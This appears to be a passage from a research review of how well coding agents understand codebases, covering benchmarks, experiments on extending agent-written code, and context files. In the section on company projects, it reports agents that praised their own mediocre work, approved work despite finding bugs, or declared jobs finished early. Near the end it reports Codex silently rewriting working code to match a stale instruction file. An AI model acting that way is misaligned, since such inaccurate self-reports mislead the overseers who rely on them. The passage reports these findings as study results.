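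In another 16% of the poor answers, the agent proposed new code when it should have explained the existing system. One user asked for a setting to change where a program saved its logs. The user wanted this because the program was crashing on Windows, where it lacked permission to create a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut to a file). GPT-5.2 produced a detailed plan for the setting, but the maintainer saw that the program would still crash in the new location and replaced the link with an ordinary copy of the file. GPT-5.2 answered the request but missed the user's need to stop the crash, which Naur would have expected someone with the theory to see.

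### Answers from the code and answers from memory

Most of the projects in SWE-QA are famous. Models have been trained on their code, manuals and design debates, so an agent may answer well while relying little on what it read during the session. This matters for whether agents can understand a codebase better than their supervisors do, because a company's private codebase has no such public record.

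*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,318 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to 134 Java projects and tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 482 of them. The models scored about 58% with no outside help and about 64% with a system that retrieved code by following the links between its parts. High-scoring answers often repeated the accepted Stack Overflow reply word for word, and scores were lower on questions posted after the models' training ended. Both models are now outdated, but any benchmark that draws on public questions and answers could still reward memorized answers.

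Researchers have since tried to exclude questions that models can answer without seeing the code. Yang and colleagues used only projects that began in 2024 or later, and discarded more than half of their last batch of candidate questions, mostly because a model could answer them without the repository. For *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) chose 26 less familiar Python projects and discarded draft questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered well without the code. On the remaining 260 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 27.69 out of 50 from memory and 40.67 as an agent with access to the files. Its correctness score more than doubled, from 3.34 to 7.34 out of 10. Its answers scored 8.12 for clarity even without the files, so a reader could not have told from the prose that most of the content was wrong.

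*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, May 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on famous projects and varied what the agents could see. Each agent answered every question once with no files, once with the code but no comments or documentation, and once with everything. Access to the code raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Documentation added less than 0.01 on 528 questions about the code, and 0.071 on 100 questions that the researchers wrote from the documentation.

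Reading the code does improve agents' scores, but the size of the gain should be interpreted carefully. A third of the score is for specific references to files and functions, and any agent that can open the repository earns almost all of those points. Documentation had a tiny effect on the 528 questions largely because the researchers had removed from the reference answers any claim that a reader could not verify in the code.

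The 0.071 is more informative, and it is surprisingly small for questions that were supposed to need the documentation. One reason may be that the model still knows Django's manual from training after the files are deleted. Another is that the stripped code keeps all its names, which explain a good deal by themselves. The result therefore does little to settle whether prose can convey a theory, as Knuth and Burke hoped. A fair test would use documentation that the model was not trained on and that explained the reasons for the code as well as how to use it.

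| Test | Code and questions | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 720 questions, 15 mostly famous Python projects | Six, including GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Best agent 70.79 out of 100 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 260 questions, 26 less familiar Python projects | Eleven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Best agent 40.67 out of 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 628 questions, 10 famous Python projects | Four, including Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Code adds 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
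| Yang and colleagues | 500 questions, 50 recent projects in 15 languages | Twenty, including GPT-5.2 (late 2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026) | Best agent 62.7% |
| Alebachew and colleagues | 482 of 1,318 questions, Java projects | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) | About 64% with structured retrieval |

The scores in the last column use different scales and graders, so they can't be ranked against one another. They also don't describe the strongest agents at the end of 2026, because developers have since released better models.

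### Whether "where" is harder than "why"

The shop example suggests that agents know a codebase's structure better than its design rationale. If so, they should find "where" questions easier than "why" questions, but the test results seem at first to conflict with each other. Peng and colleagues report that "where" questions are among the hard ones and "why" questions are the easiest. Lyu and colleagues report that locating code is easy and that questions about causes, particularly design rationale, are much harder.

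Their detailed scores differ less than these summaries do. The table gives averages over six models in SWE-QA and five commercial models in SWE-QA-Pro, with the SWE-QA-Pro scores doubled so that both columns are out of 100.

| Question | SWE-QA | SWE-QA-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Where is this name defined or used? | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| Where is this feature? | 66.4 | 80.0 |
| Where do the data or the flow of control go? | 65.1 | 72.4 |
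| Why did the developers design it this way? | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| Why does this part exist? | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Why does it perform as it does? | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| All questions | 67.9 | 76.1 |

The three kinds of "where" question rank in the same order of difficulty in both tests, as do the three kinds of "why" question. Among the "where" questions, names are the easiest to find and data flow is the hardest to follow. In SWE-QA-Pro, design rationale scores slightly above the average for all questions, which contradicts the claim that it is especially hard. The "why" group scores low because half of its questions are about performance. In SWE-QA, "what" questions are the lowest-scoring group, at 65.8, and questions about overall architecture score lowest of all, at 61.8.

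The results still conflict. In SWE-QA, agents are better at explaining a design than at finding a name, but in SWE-QA-Pro they are better at finding a name. The choice of models can't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on both and its scores show the same reversal.

The filter in SWE-QA-Pro probably accounts for some of it. Lyu and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without looking at the code. For instance, SWE-QA asks why a method puts off a piece of work until another part of the program needs the result. An experienced programmer or a language model could guess that this avoids unnecessary work. Hardly anyone can guess which file a function is in, so the filter would have kept more of the "where" questions.

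The grading may also matter. SWE-QA-Pro requires answers to cite files and line numbers, which an agent that has just located something already has. Some "where" questions in SWE-QA are also harder than they look. One asks for the helper functions that a conversion step delegates to, so the agent has to trace a chain of calls before it can name a location. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the SWE-QA-Pro filter to the SWE-QA questions and checking whether the advantage of "why" questions shrinks.

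Neither test shows that agents know why developers made their decisions. The reference answers came from models and experts studying the repository, and a grader gives credit to any answer that resembles the reference. If the reference is a plausible guess, an agent that makes the same guess gets full credit.

### The missing developers

The obvious way to test whether an agent understands a codebase better than its supervisor is to give both the same questions. None of these five benchmarks had developers who know the code take the test under the same conditions as the agents, so a score of 62.7% could be well above or well below what a typical maintainer would get.

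People wrote and judged answers in these tests, but were not scored themselves. In SWE-QA, two experts who knew the projects answered each question independently with the help of AI tools, and a third joined them if they disagreed. In SWE-QA-Pro, human annotators explored the code and wrote their own answers to compare with an agent's. Either team could have produced a rough human score by grading the first human drafts against the final reference answers, though SWE-QA's score would be for people with AI assistance.

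The accepted replies in RepoProbe come closest to showing what a maintainer knows, but they cannot serve as a baseline. Each checklist is drawn from the accepted reply, so that reply would get nearly full marks whatever it said. Maintainers also choose which questions to answer, and questions that nobody could answer are left out of the set. A proper comparison would have a maintainer answer questions that someone else had picked, perhaps once from memory and once with the files open.

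Even then, the existing questions would favour the agent. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the question and the code together contained everything needed for the answer. Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter filter to most of their questions, removing any that depended on comments or documentation. These filters make sense in a test of how well agents read code, since nobody can find a fact in code that doesn't contain it. But they also remove the questions on which a supervisor has the clearest advantage, such as why the shop sends its orders every thirty minutes.

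## Experiments in which agents extend code written by agents

The agents in those tests read code that a person or a script had written. At a company where agents write most of the new code, an agent will often have to change code from an earlier session, perhaps of the same model. Several groups tested something close to this in 2026, and most of their agents did worse on agent-written code than on human code. These tests bear on supervision because people tend to find their own code easier to change than a stranger's, and if the same goes for agents, they have an advantage over any supervisor who knows the code only from reading it.

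Such results don't prove that the agents misunderstood the code, because the code itself may have been faulty. Faulty code makes the next feature harder to build even for someone who understands the code perfectly.

### The same change on human code and on agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents the same task on two versions of a repository that differed mainly in who had written a few functions. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two tasks in a row:

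1. The researchers take a repository as it stood before a past fix and delete the bodies of certain functions, leaving their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it. The developers' original code serves as the human version.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the original passed and still fails the tests for the later fix. As far as the tests can tell, it then does the same job as the original and leaves the next task undone.
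4. An agent with the same model attempts the later fix twice, once on each version, and the benchmark's own tests decide whether it succeeded.

The team drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, and two models that anyone can download, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Many agent versions failed the filter in step 3, so the main comparison covers the 406 tasks common to all four models.

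On SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resolved 46.3% of the tasks when it started from human code and 38.6% when it started from its own, a drop of 7.7 percentage points, or about one-sixth. The table gives this difference for each model and benchmark. A minus sign means the agent did worse on its own code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
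| SWE-Bench Verified | -5.1 | -1.0 | -3.0 | -6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | -3.1 | +3.1 | -3.1 | -3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | -7.7 | +0.8 | -13.1 | -6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | -12.5 | -6.2 | 0.0 |

The agents did at least as well on their own code in four of the 16 comparisons, but three of those four results rest on very few tasks. FeatBench has only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain comes from one extra success and GPT-5's large drop from two failures. The percentages for SWE-Bench Multilingual fit a set of 32 tasks, so every difference in that row is also a single task. On the two larger benchmarks, the agents did worse on their own code in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5's results on both of these benchmarks were almost the same whoever wrote the code it started from.

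In 454 of the roughly 2,500 paired runs, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64.3% of these cases, it succeeded only on the human version. Some of these differences are surely luck, since Patel and colleagues ran each agent once per version and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But luck alone should favor each version about equally.

### What the agents had changed without anyone noticing

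To find out what set the human wins apart, the team used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. They found no detectable increase in the odds of a later failure when the agent's first version showed the usual signs of unmaintainable code, such as more paths through it, deeper nesting or more lines than the human version.

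How the code handled bad input and errors did matter. When the agent's version differed from the human version in this respect, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model did the labelling, and a human auditor agreed with it on 48 of 50 cases. The human version also tended to be the only one that led to success on easier tasks and when the agent added more lines to its own code than to the human code in the follow-on task.

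Suppose a function in the shop's software looks up an order. The original raises an error if the order doesn't exist, while an agent's replacement returns an empty order. No test looks up a missing order, so both versions pass. The cancel feature, added later, relies on that error to tell customers they mistyped their order number. With the agent's version, the shop confirms the cancellation of an order that never existed.

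Differences of this kind explain only part of the gap. When a model examined 262 cases in which the agent had failed only on its own version, it traced the failing test to an earlier difference in behaviour in 20.6% of them. In 85.9%, the agent had left that difference unchanged while making the later fix. This does not necessarily show a failure of understanding, because the agent had no information showing that the original behaved differently. Once the human code is gone, there is no record of how it handled a missing order unless somebody wrote it down. Storey calls this intent debt, and a human newcomer would have had the same problem.

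Agents may also score lower on agent-written code even if a newcomer would find it as clear as the human version. Developers wrote the later tests with their own code in front of them, so a test may depend on a detail of that code that the task description doesn't mention. The models may have seen the original code and its fix in training, and a remembered fix would suit that code better than an agent's version.

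Comparing agent-written code with human code can't isolate the effect of authorship. That would require having Claude make the same change to its own code and to GPT-5's. CodeThread does show that using the same model as the code's author isn't enough to make up for the code's flaws.

### Faulty code or misunderstood code

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the changes in order, building on its own earlier code. It also attempted the second and third changes starting from the developers' code for the earlier ones, so each of these later changes had two results to compare. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

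All ten combinations did worse when building on their own earlier code than on the developers' code, by 5.6 points on average. When success also required the tests for earlier changes to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points, mainly because two thirds of the repositories the agents had built were already failing earlier tests when the next task began. In one project, an agent split its input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own code because it reused the faulty logic.

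Pan and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code, with a confidence interval from -0.5 to 6.1. The interval is compatible with no difference and rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. So most of the penalty comes from bugs in the agent's own earlier code, and much less comes from code that works but is hard to build on.

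The bugs may still involve a lack of understanding. An agent that knew what its earlier code was supposed to do might have repaired the line-splitting instead of copying it. Whether it could have known depends on how much of the earlier request it could still see, because it is hard to tell from code alone whether it does what was requested.

There is also weak evidence that agents have an advantage on code they wrote themselves. When an agent's earlier changes had touched the functions that the next task modified, it was more likely to succeed only on its own version, and it used fewer tokens. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. Agents may find their own functions easier to navigate, or the earlier change may simply have done part of the next task already.

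These results are hard to reconcile with CodeThread's, where agents still did worse even though the filter also removed agent code that failed existing tests. Part of the reason may be that CodeThread's tests favored the developers' code. CodeThread used the original benchmark tests as they were, while Pan and colleagues had reviewers check that each hidden test followed from the written instructions, and also checked that later instructions didn't depend on details of the developers' code. The projects differ too. Half of those in Pan and colleagues' study have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and a typical change touches one file and 17 lines, so a bad design has little opportunity to cause trouble.

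Overall, this evidence supports Monperrus more than Naur, because a repository that passes its tests seems to be about equally good as a starting point, whoever wrote it. But the compiler Naur described took years to decay, and these sequences stop after three changes, so they may be too short to show similar decay.

### Building on the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly, across 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, agents build a code search tool. At the first checkpoint the tool handles only Python files, at the second it must also handle JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth it must find structural patterns, apply automatic fixes and support three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout has to rewrite much of its code.

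The agent starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, with the new requirements and the files left from the previous one, and never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests and those of every earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

The low figure understates how well the programs worked. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints if tests from earlier checkpoints don't count, and 66.8% if only each checkpoint's core tests count. Most of its programs did their main job but failed on details, some of which were missing from the requirements and had to be inferred by the agent.

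As the problems progressed, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own earlier code may have caused this, or the later features may simply be harder. Testing which explanation is right would require giving the agent a well-built program at the fifth checkpoint and seeing whether it did better. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately did not do this because they wanted agents to build on their own earlier decisions.

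They measured the decline in the code itself with a score called erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ------------------------------------------------
                   total mass of all functions
```

Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, this is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a program has two functions, one with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, the other with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. Their masses are 12 × √100 = 120 and 4 × √25 = 20. Only the larger function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120 / 140, or about 0.86. If a programmer split the larger function into two with complexities of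 7 and 6, erosion would drop to zero, although the program would contain the same decisions.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. On one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for seven different options. Group B in Naur's account also patched around a facility that was already there.

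For comparison, the researchers measured up to 30 points in the history of each of 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the latest versions of the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, was 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. The gap in levels is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison of rates is less reliable because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while a step in a human repository may change a few lines of a mature one.

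It is less clear that erosion makes code harder to extend. A program's erosion had a correlation of -0.018 with the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint, which is practically zero, and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

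One reason may be that the score ignores where the complexity is. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) raises this objection after finding erosion too noisy to rank two program designs. In the shop example, a tangled function that prints the annual stock report does little harm if nobody has to change it. The same tangle in the code that handles every order makes work harder each week, but both programs could have the same erosion score.

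### Newer models and longer histories

The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score. It solved 16.33% of the checkpoints, or 32, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14.29% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 13.27%. On the core tests alone, Opus 5.5 has raised the best score to 73.98%. In GPT-6 Astra's best run, its verbosity was 0.158, lower than the average of the human repositories, but its erosion was still high at 0.559.

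These models do much better than their predecessors on other tests, so it is odd that the main score has barely changed. Unstated edge cases are a likely cause, because an agent can understand its program thoroughly and still guess wrong about what a hidden test requires. Like the question benchmarks, this one has no human score for comparison.

Agents also struggle with long tasks when they start from human-written code. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to make all the changes between one release of an open-source project and the next, which meant editing 21 files on average. GPT-5.2, which resolves 72.8% of the single fixes in SWE-bench Verified, resolved 22.9% of these 48 tasks. The paper gives 25% as the best result, but its table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another. Bad agent code can't explain any of these scores, because the repositories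 contained none at the start. The size of a task alone can make an agent fail, and that may account for some of the decline in SlopCodeBench.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents' changes accumulate over as many as 20 rounds. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of real development history, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes). In every round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another implements them in the code from the previous round. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half the tasks.

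The instructions forbade both agents from running the tests themselves, so the one that changed the code couldn't check its work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary harness breaks its own code without noticing.

### Agents that remember writing the code

In CodeThread, a separate run of the harness produces each piece of code, and Orlanski and colleagues deliberately withhold the earlier conversation. Both experiments therefore test an agent that has the same training as the one that wrote the code but lacks the context of the session that produced it.

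In most repositories, an agent that modifies agent-written code is probably new to that code. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the agent is nearly always the same product that wrote the code. GitHub Copilot made 151 of the 166 agent modifications to code that agents had written under human supervision, and 143 of those 151 changed lines Copilot had written. But half of these self-modifications came at least 42 days after the original pull request was merged, when the first session was most likely long over.

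Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 agent-written and 508 human-written files in 100 popular repositories, and found that people made 83% of the later commits to the agent-written files. The true figure may be lower, since an agent's work counts as human if someone commits it under their own name. The agent-written files needed fewer and smaller changes than the human-written ones, and a smaller share of those changes were bug fixes (11.7% against 16.8%). These results seem to contradict the experiments. The agents' code may have been sound, but Sawada and colleagues point out that it may also be code that nobody runs, or that nobody understands well enough to change. The files date from July 2025 or earlier, so the study covers only older agents.

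To test how well an agent understands code it wrote, an experiment has to let the agent keep both its memory and its code. *No Reset* (2026) lets agents keep only their memory. They work through 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, grouped by repository and in historical order, and keep their conversation and saved files from one task to the next. But before each task, the harness switches the repository to the developers' version, so an agent's previous solution is gone even if the agent remembers writing it.

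*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) includes a comparison between an agent continuing work on its own code and agents new to that code. The agents build a program and check its output against that of an existing reference program. After GPT-6.1 Sol had worked for 8.2 hours on a project called delta, the researchers resumed its session and also started two fresh sessions of the same model on the same code. The fresh sessions overtook the resumed one within half an hour, even though only the resumed one had the memory of writing the code.

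The author focused on the wrong problem because of what it remembered. Its context listed one unfinished item, a set of stored outputs for syntax highlighting (the colouring of code on screen). In the next hour, 52 of its 55 checks against the reference program concerned that item, though only one of the 173 hidden tests it was failing involved highlighting in different languages. It finished the hour passing 776 of 949 tests, the same number as at the start. The fresh sessions, which had no such list, compared 37 and 22 features with the reference program, while the author compared six, and they soon found things to fix.

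Losing memory to compaction can't be the whole explanation, because the author's work had begun to narrow before the harness compacted its context. Delta also isn't typical. On two other projects, lightningcss and solar, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a point.

In the one comparison of this kind, memory gave the agent that wrote the code no visible advantage in passing tests, and on one project it led that agent to pursue the wrong work. Someone who knows the code very well can still make that mistake. To test which session understood the program better, the researchers could have asked all three the same questions about it at the 8.2-hour mark, before any of them made further changes.

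## Notes and context files that carry knowledge between sessions

The delta experiment was unusual because it let an agent resume the session in which it had written the code. Agents normally have to rely on written records instead.

### What outlasts a session

| Record | What it carries forward | What exposes a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests | The program's behaviour | A failing test |
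| Commit history | Which lines changed and when, with a short message | Nothing checks the message |
| Context file | Instructions, conventions, often an outline of the folders | Usually nothing until someone notices |
| Progress log | What earlier sessions finished and what comes next | The next session, if it runs the program |
| Plan or decision log | Intended steps, and choices made along the way | A reader who compares it with the code |
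| Compaction summary | A shortened version of one session, for that session's own use | The full transcript, if anyone opens it |
| Stored memories | Lessons that the harness retrieves for later tasks | Poor results on those tasks |

Agents learn a good deal that never gets into any of these records. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer reports that agents ran many test cases on the command line but didn't save them unless asked. Saved cases would have helped later sessions catch the same faults. An instruction in the context file might have led agents to save them, but the programmer also found that agents often failed to reread that file. This is one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

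### The start of a session, step by step

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. Its example task is to build a copy of the chat site claude.ai.

A setup agent runs once and expands the short request into a file of more than 200 features. Each feature has steps for checking it and a field that marks it as not yet passing. For example, one feature is that the "New Chat" button creates a new conversation. The agent also writes a setup script and a progress log, and makes the first commit.

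Every later session begins in the same order, which the guide *Initializer + Coding Agent* sets out:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the commit history to see what changed recently.
2. It reads the progress log, where earlier sessions recorded what they did.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the item with the highest priority.

The agent then works on that one feature. Before the session ends, it has to update the records and leave code that another developer could build on without cleaning it up first.

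Anthropic designed this routine to address two failures. First, agents tended to attempt the whole site at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next session then had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the program working again. Second, an agent starting a session later in the project would see a lot of working code and declare the job finished, which is harder to do with a list of 150 features that still fail.

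These records mostly describe progress. An agent that reads them learns that the cancel button works and the address form doesn't, but not necessarily why the program stores orders as it does. A log could also record what went wrong, for example that restocking items inside the refund function broke the annual stock report. Without that line, a later agent may repeat the mistake.

How much the notes need to carry also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, and compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context completely and start a new agent with a hand-over file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the company went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this case as a warning that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and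 that these go out of date as models improve.

### Codebases that agents wrote almost alone

The most detailed accounts of such projects come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell the agents involved and chose which projects to describe, so their success stories are somewhat less trustworthy. Their accounts of failure are more credible, since neither company had much reason to invent them. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all of these projects.

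*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that started from an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests without requiring human review. Even counting all seven engineers, Codex had written more than 140,000 lines per engineer.

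In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Each session started in a fresh container with a copy of the repository. The agent claimed a task by saving a small text file named after the task, so no other agent would pick it. When the agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file, and the harness started a new session.

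In the third project, Anthropic had three agents build whole applications, such as a tool for making retro video games, from requests of one to four sentences. One agent planned, one wrote the code and one tested the running program.

| Project | What it kept in writing | Where agents went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopopolo's product | A short AGENTS.md that points to design documents, plans with decision logs, and quality grades for each part of the code | Copied poor patterns already in the code; missed constraints when AGENTS.md was one huge file | Set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria, judged results, decided which rules to enforce |
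| Carlini's compiler | READMEs, progress files, task files, notes on failed approaches | Rewrote functions that already existed; broke old features while adding new ones | Specified parts of the design, found and built the tests |
| Anthropic's applications | A product specification, a checklist for each stage, feedback that agents passed to one another as files | Praised their own mediocre work; found real bugs and approved the work anyway | Wrote the grading criteria, read the logs, corrected the testing agent's instructions over several rounds |

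OpenAI's team first put everything into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context space that the task and the code needed, accumulated stale rules, and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to about 100 lines that tell an agent where to look. When a written rule wasn't enough, the engineers turned it into an automatic check whose error message explains the fix. Another agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code.

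According to Lopopolo, anything an agent can't access while it runs, including chat threads and people's memories, effectively doesn't exist for it. The team therefore moved decisions from chat into the repository, which Storey recommends doing to counter intent debt. Lopopolo reports no measure of how well the agents or the engineers understood the result, and writes that nobody yet knows how such a system's architecture will hold up over years. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a commentary published on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, doubts that a harness can make all of a developer's experience explicit.

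The compiler project is a closer parallel to Naur's story. Late in the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones, even though they had READMEs and progress files. Carlini's stricter automatic testing helped, but new features and fixes were still breaking old ones when the project reached the limit of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Naur would expect this from programmers who lack the theory of a program, though a model at the limit of its ability might do the same even with perfect notes.

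A compiler is also a favourable case for agents that depend on written records. Good test suites for compilers already existed, and Carlini could compare results with GCC, an established compiler, whenever the agents got stuck. The shop in the running example has no equivalent system to check against. Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more once agents do the implementation.

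### Whether context files match the code

OpenAI's team complained that a long context file "rots instantly". Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, tested this on 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. They looked at path claims and dependency rules. A path claim names a file or folder, as in "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A dependency rule restricts which parts of the program may use others, as in "the core layer cannot import api, cli or utils".

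A program checked 41,090 paths named in context files and could not find 5.3% of them. Many of the missing paths were not mistakes, because the text was giving an example or describing a folder on the user's own computer. The researchers read a sample and judged 42% to be real errors, which puts the true error rate at about 2.2%. The same method gave 3.5% for README files, which developers write mainly for people. Slightly more than half of the real errors in context files had been wrong from the start, and some of these named folders in a planned layout that nobody ever built.

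Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written. Only 2.6% went stale during the study, usually within a month. Somebody removed or corrected 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. So a stale path tends to get fixed at once or not for a long time. The study covered a median of only 67 days per file, which is too short to show what happens over years.

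*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) seems to show a worse problem, with stale references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Most of the difference comes from counting repositories with at least one stale reference, since only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were stale. The true share of repositories could be higher or lower, because the method missed references added after a file's first version, and only 64% were genuine when one of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references. Ghimire and Damian's projects look similar by this measure, since 28% had at least one path that the checker couldn't find. An agent can trust nearly every name in a context file, but in many projects it will eventually encounter a wrong one.

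The dependency rules were much less reliable. In 115 projects, Ghimire and Damian found 184 that a program could test. They confirmed by hand that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule was written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The real share is probably higher, because the program missed violations in five of 40 rules it passed.

In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One team banned a standard Go package from its business code, which used the package in 107 places. Another team wrote that it was removing MUI, a user-interface library, and its imports of MUI fell from 132 when it wrote the rule to 74 at the end of the study. Rules like these describe the architecture a team wants, and most files contain no note that the code doesn't match it yet.

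It is hard to tell how many of these files agents wrote. A quarter of them had a trace of an agent in their first commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, but agents often leave no trace. The share of missing paths was about the same in files with a trace (4.9%) as in files without one (5.5%). Most of the broken rules (24 of 33) came from commits without a trace, so agents' inventions are unlikely to explain them all.

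The researchers also compared how often agents and people break the rules. They confirmed new violations in five of 1,728 agent-assisted commits and nine of 5,752 others. The agents' rate is about 1.8 times as high, but with 14 violations in total the difference could easily be chance.

### Why a correct map can leave out the design

A context file for a shop's codebase could list every folder correctly and still not mention why orders go out in batches. Folder paths are easy to keep accurate because anyone can check them with one command. An agent can run that command too, so the list gives it little that it couldn't find out by itself.

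A dependency rule comes closer to the design, since it forbids something that the code would otherwise allow. But a rule without a stated reason doesn't show whether it still applies, whether it has exceptions, or what would go wrong if someone broke it. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents came without a reason. Naur doubted that documents could ever carry the theory of a program, but most of these documents include few of the reasons that could be written down.

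### When the file and the code disagree

A context file may conflict with the code. To test how agents respond, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one set of conventions and the context file prescribed another. For example, all the existing modules might report their progress through Python's logging system while the file still listed `print` as the convention. Each project came with a feature request that forced the agent to choose between the two sets of conventions several times.

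The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, both far newer than the models in the company reports. They followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests failed in 17 of them.

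Claude Code had clearly seen how the code worked, so its problem was deciding which source to believe. Xu and Wu think this problem arose because the harness presents the context file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that malicious text in a web page can't take over the agent.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's context file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

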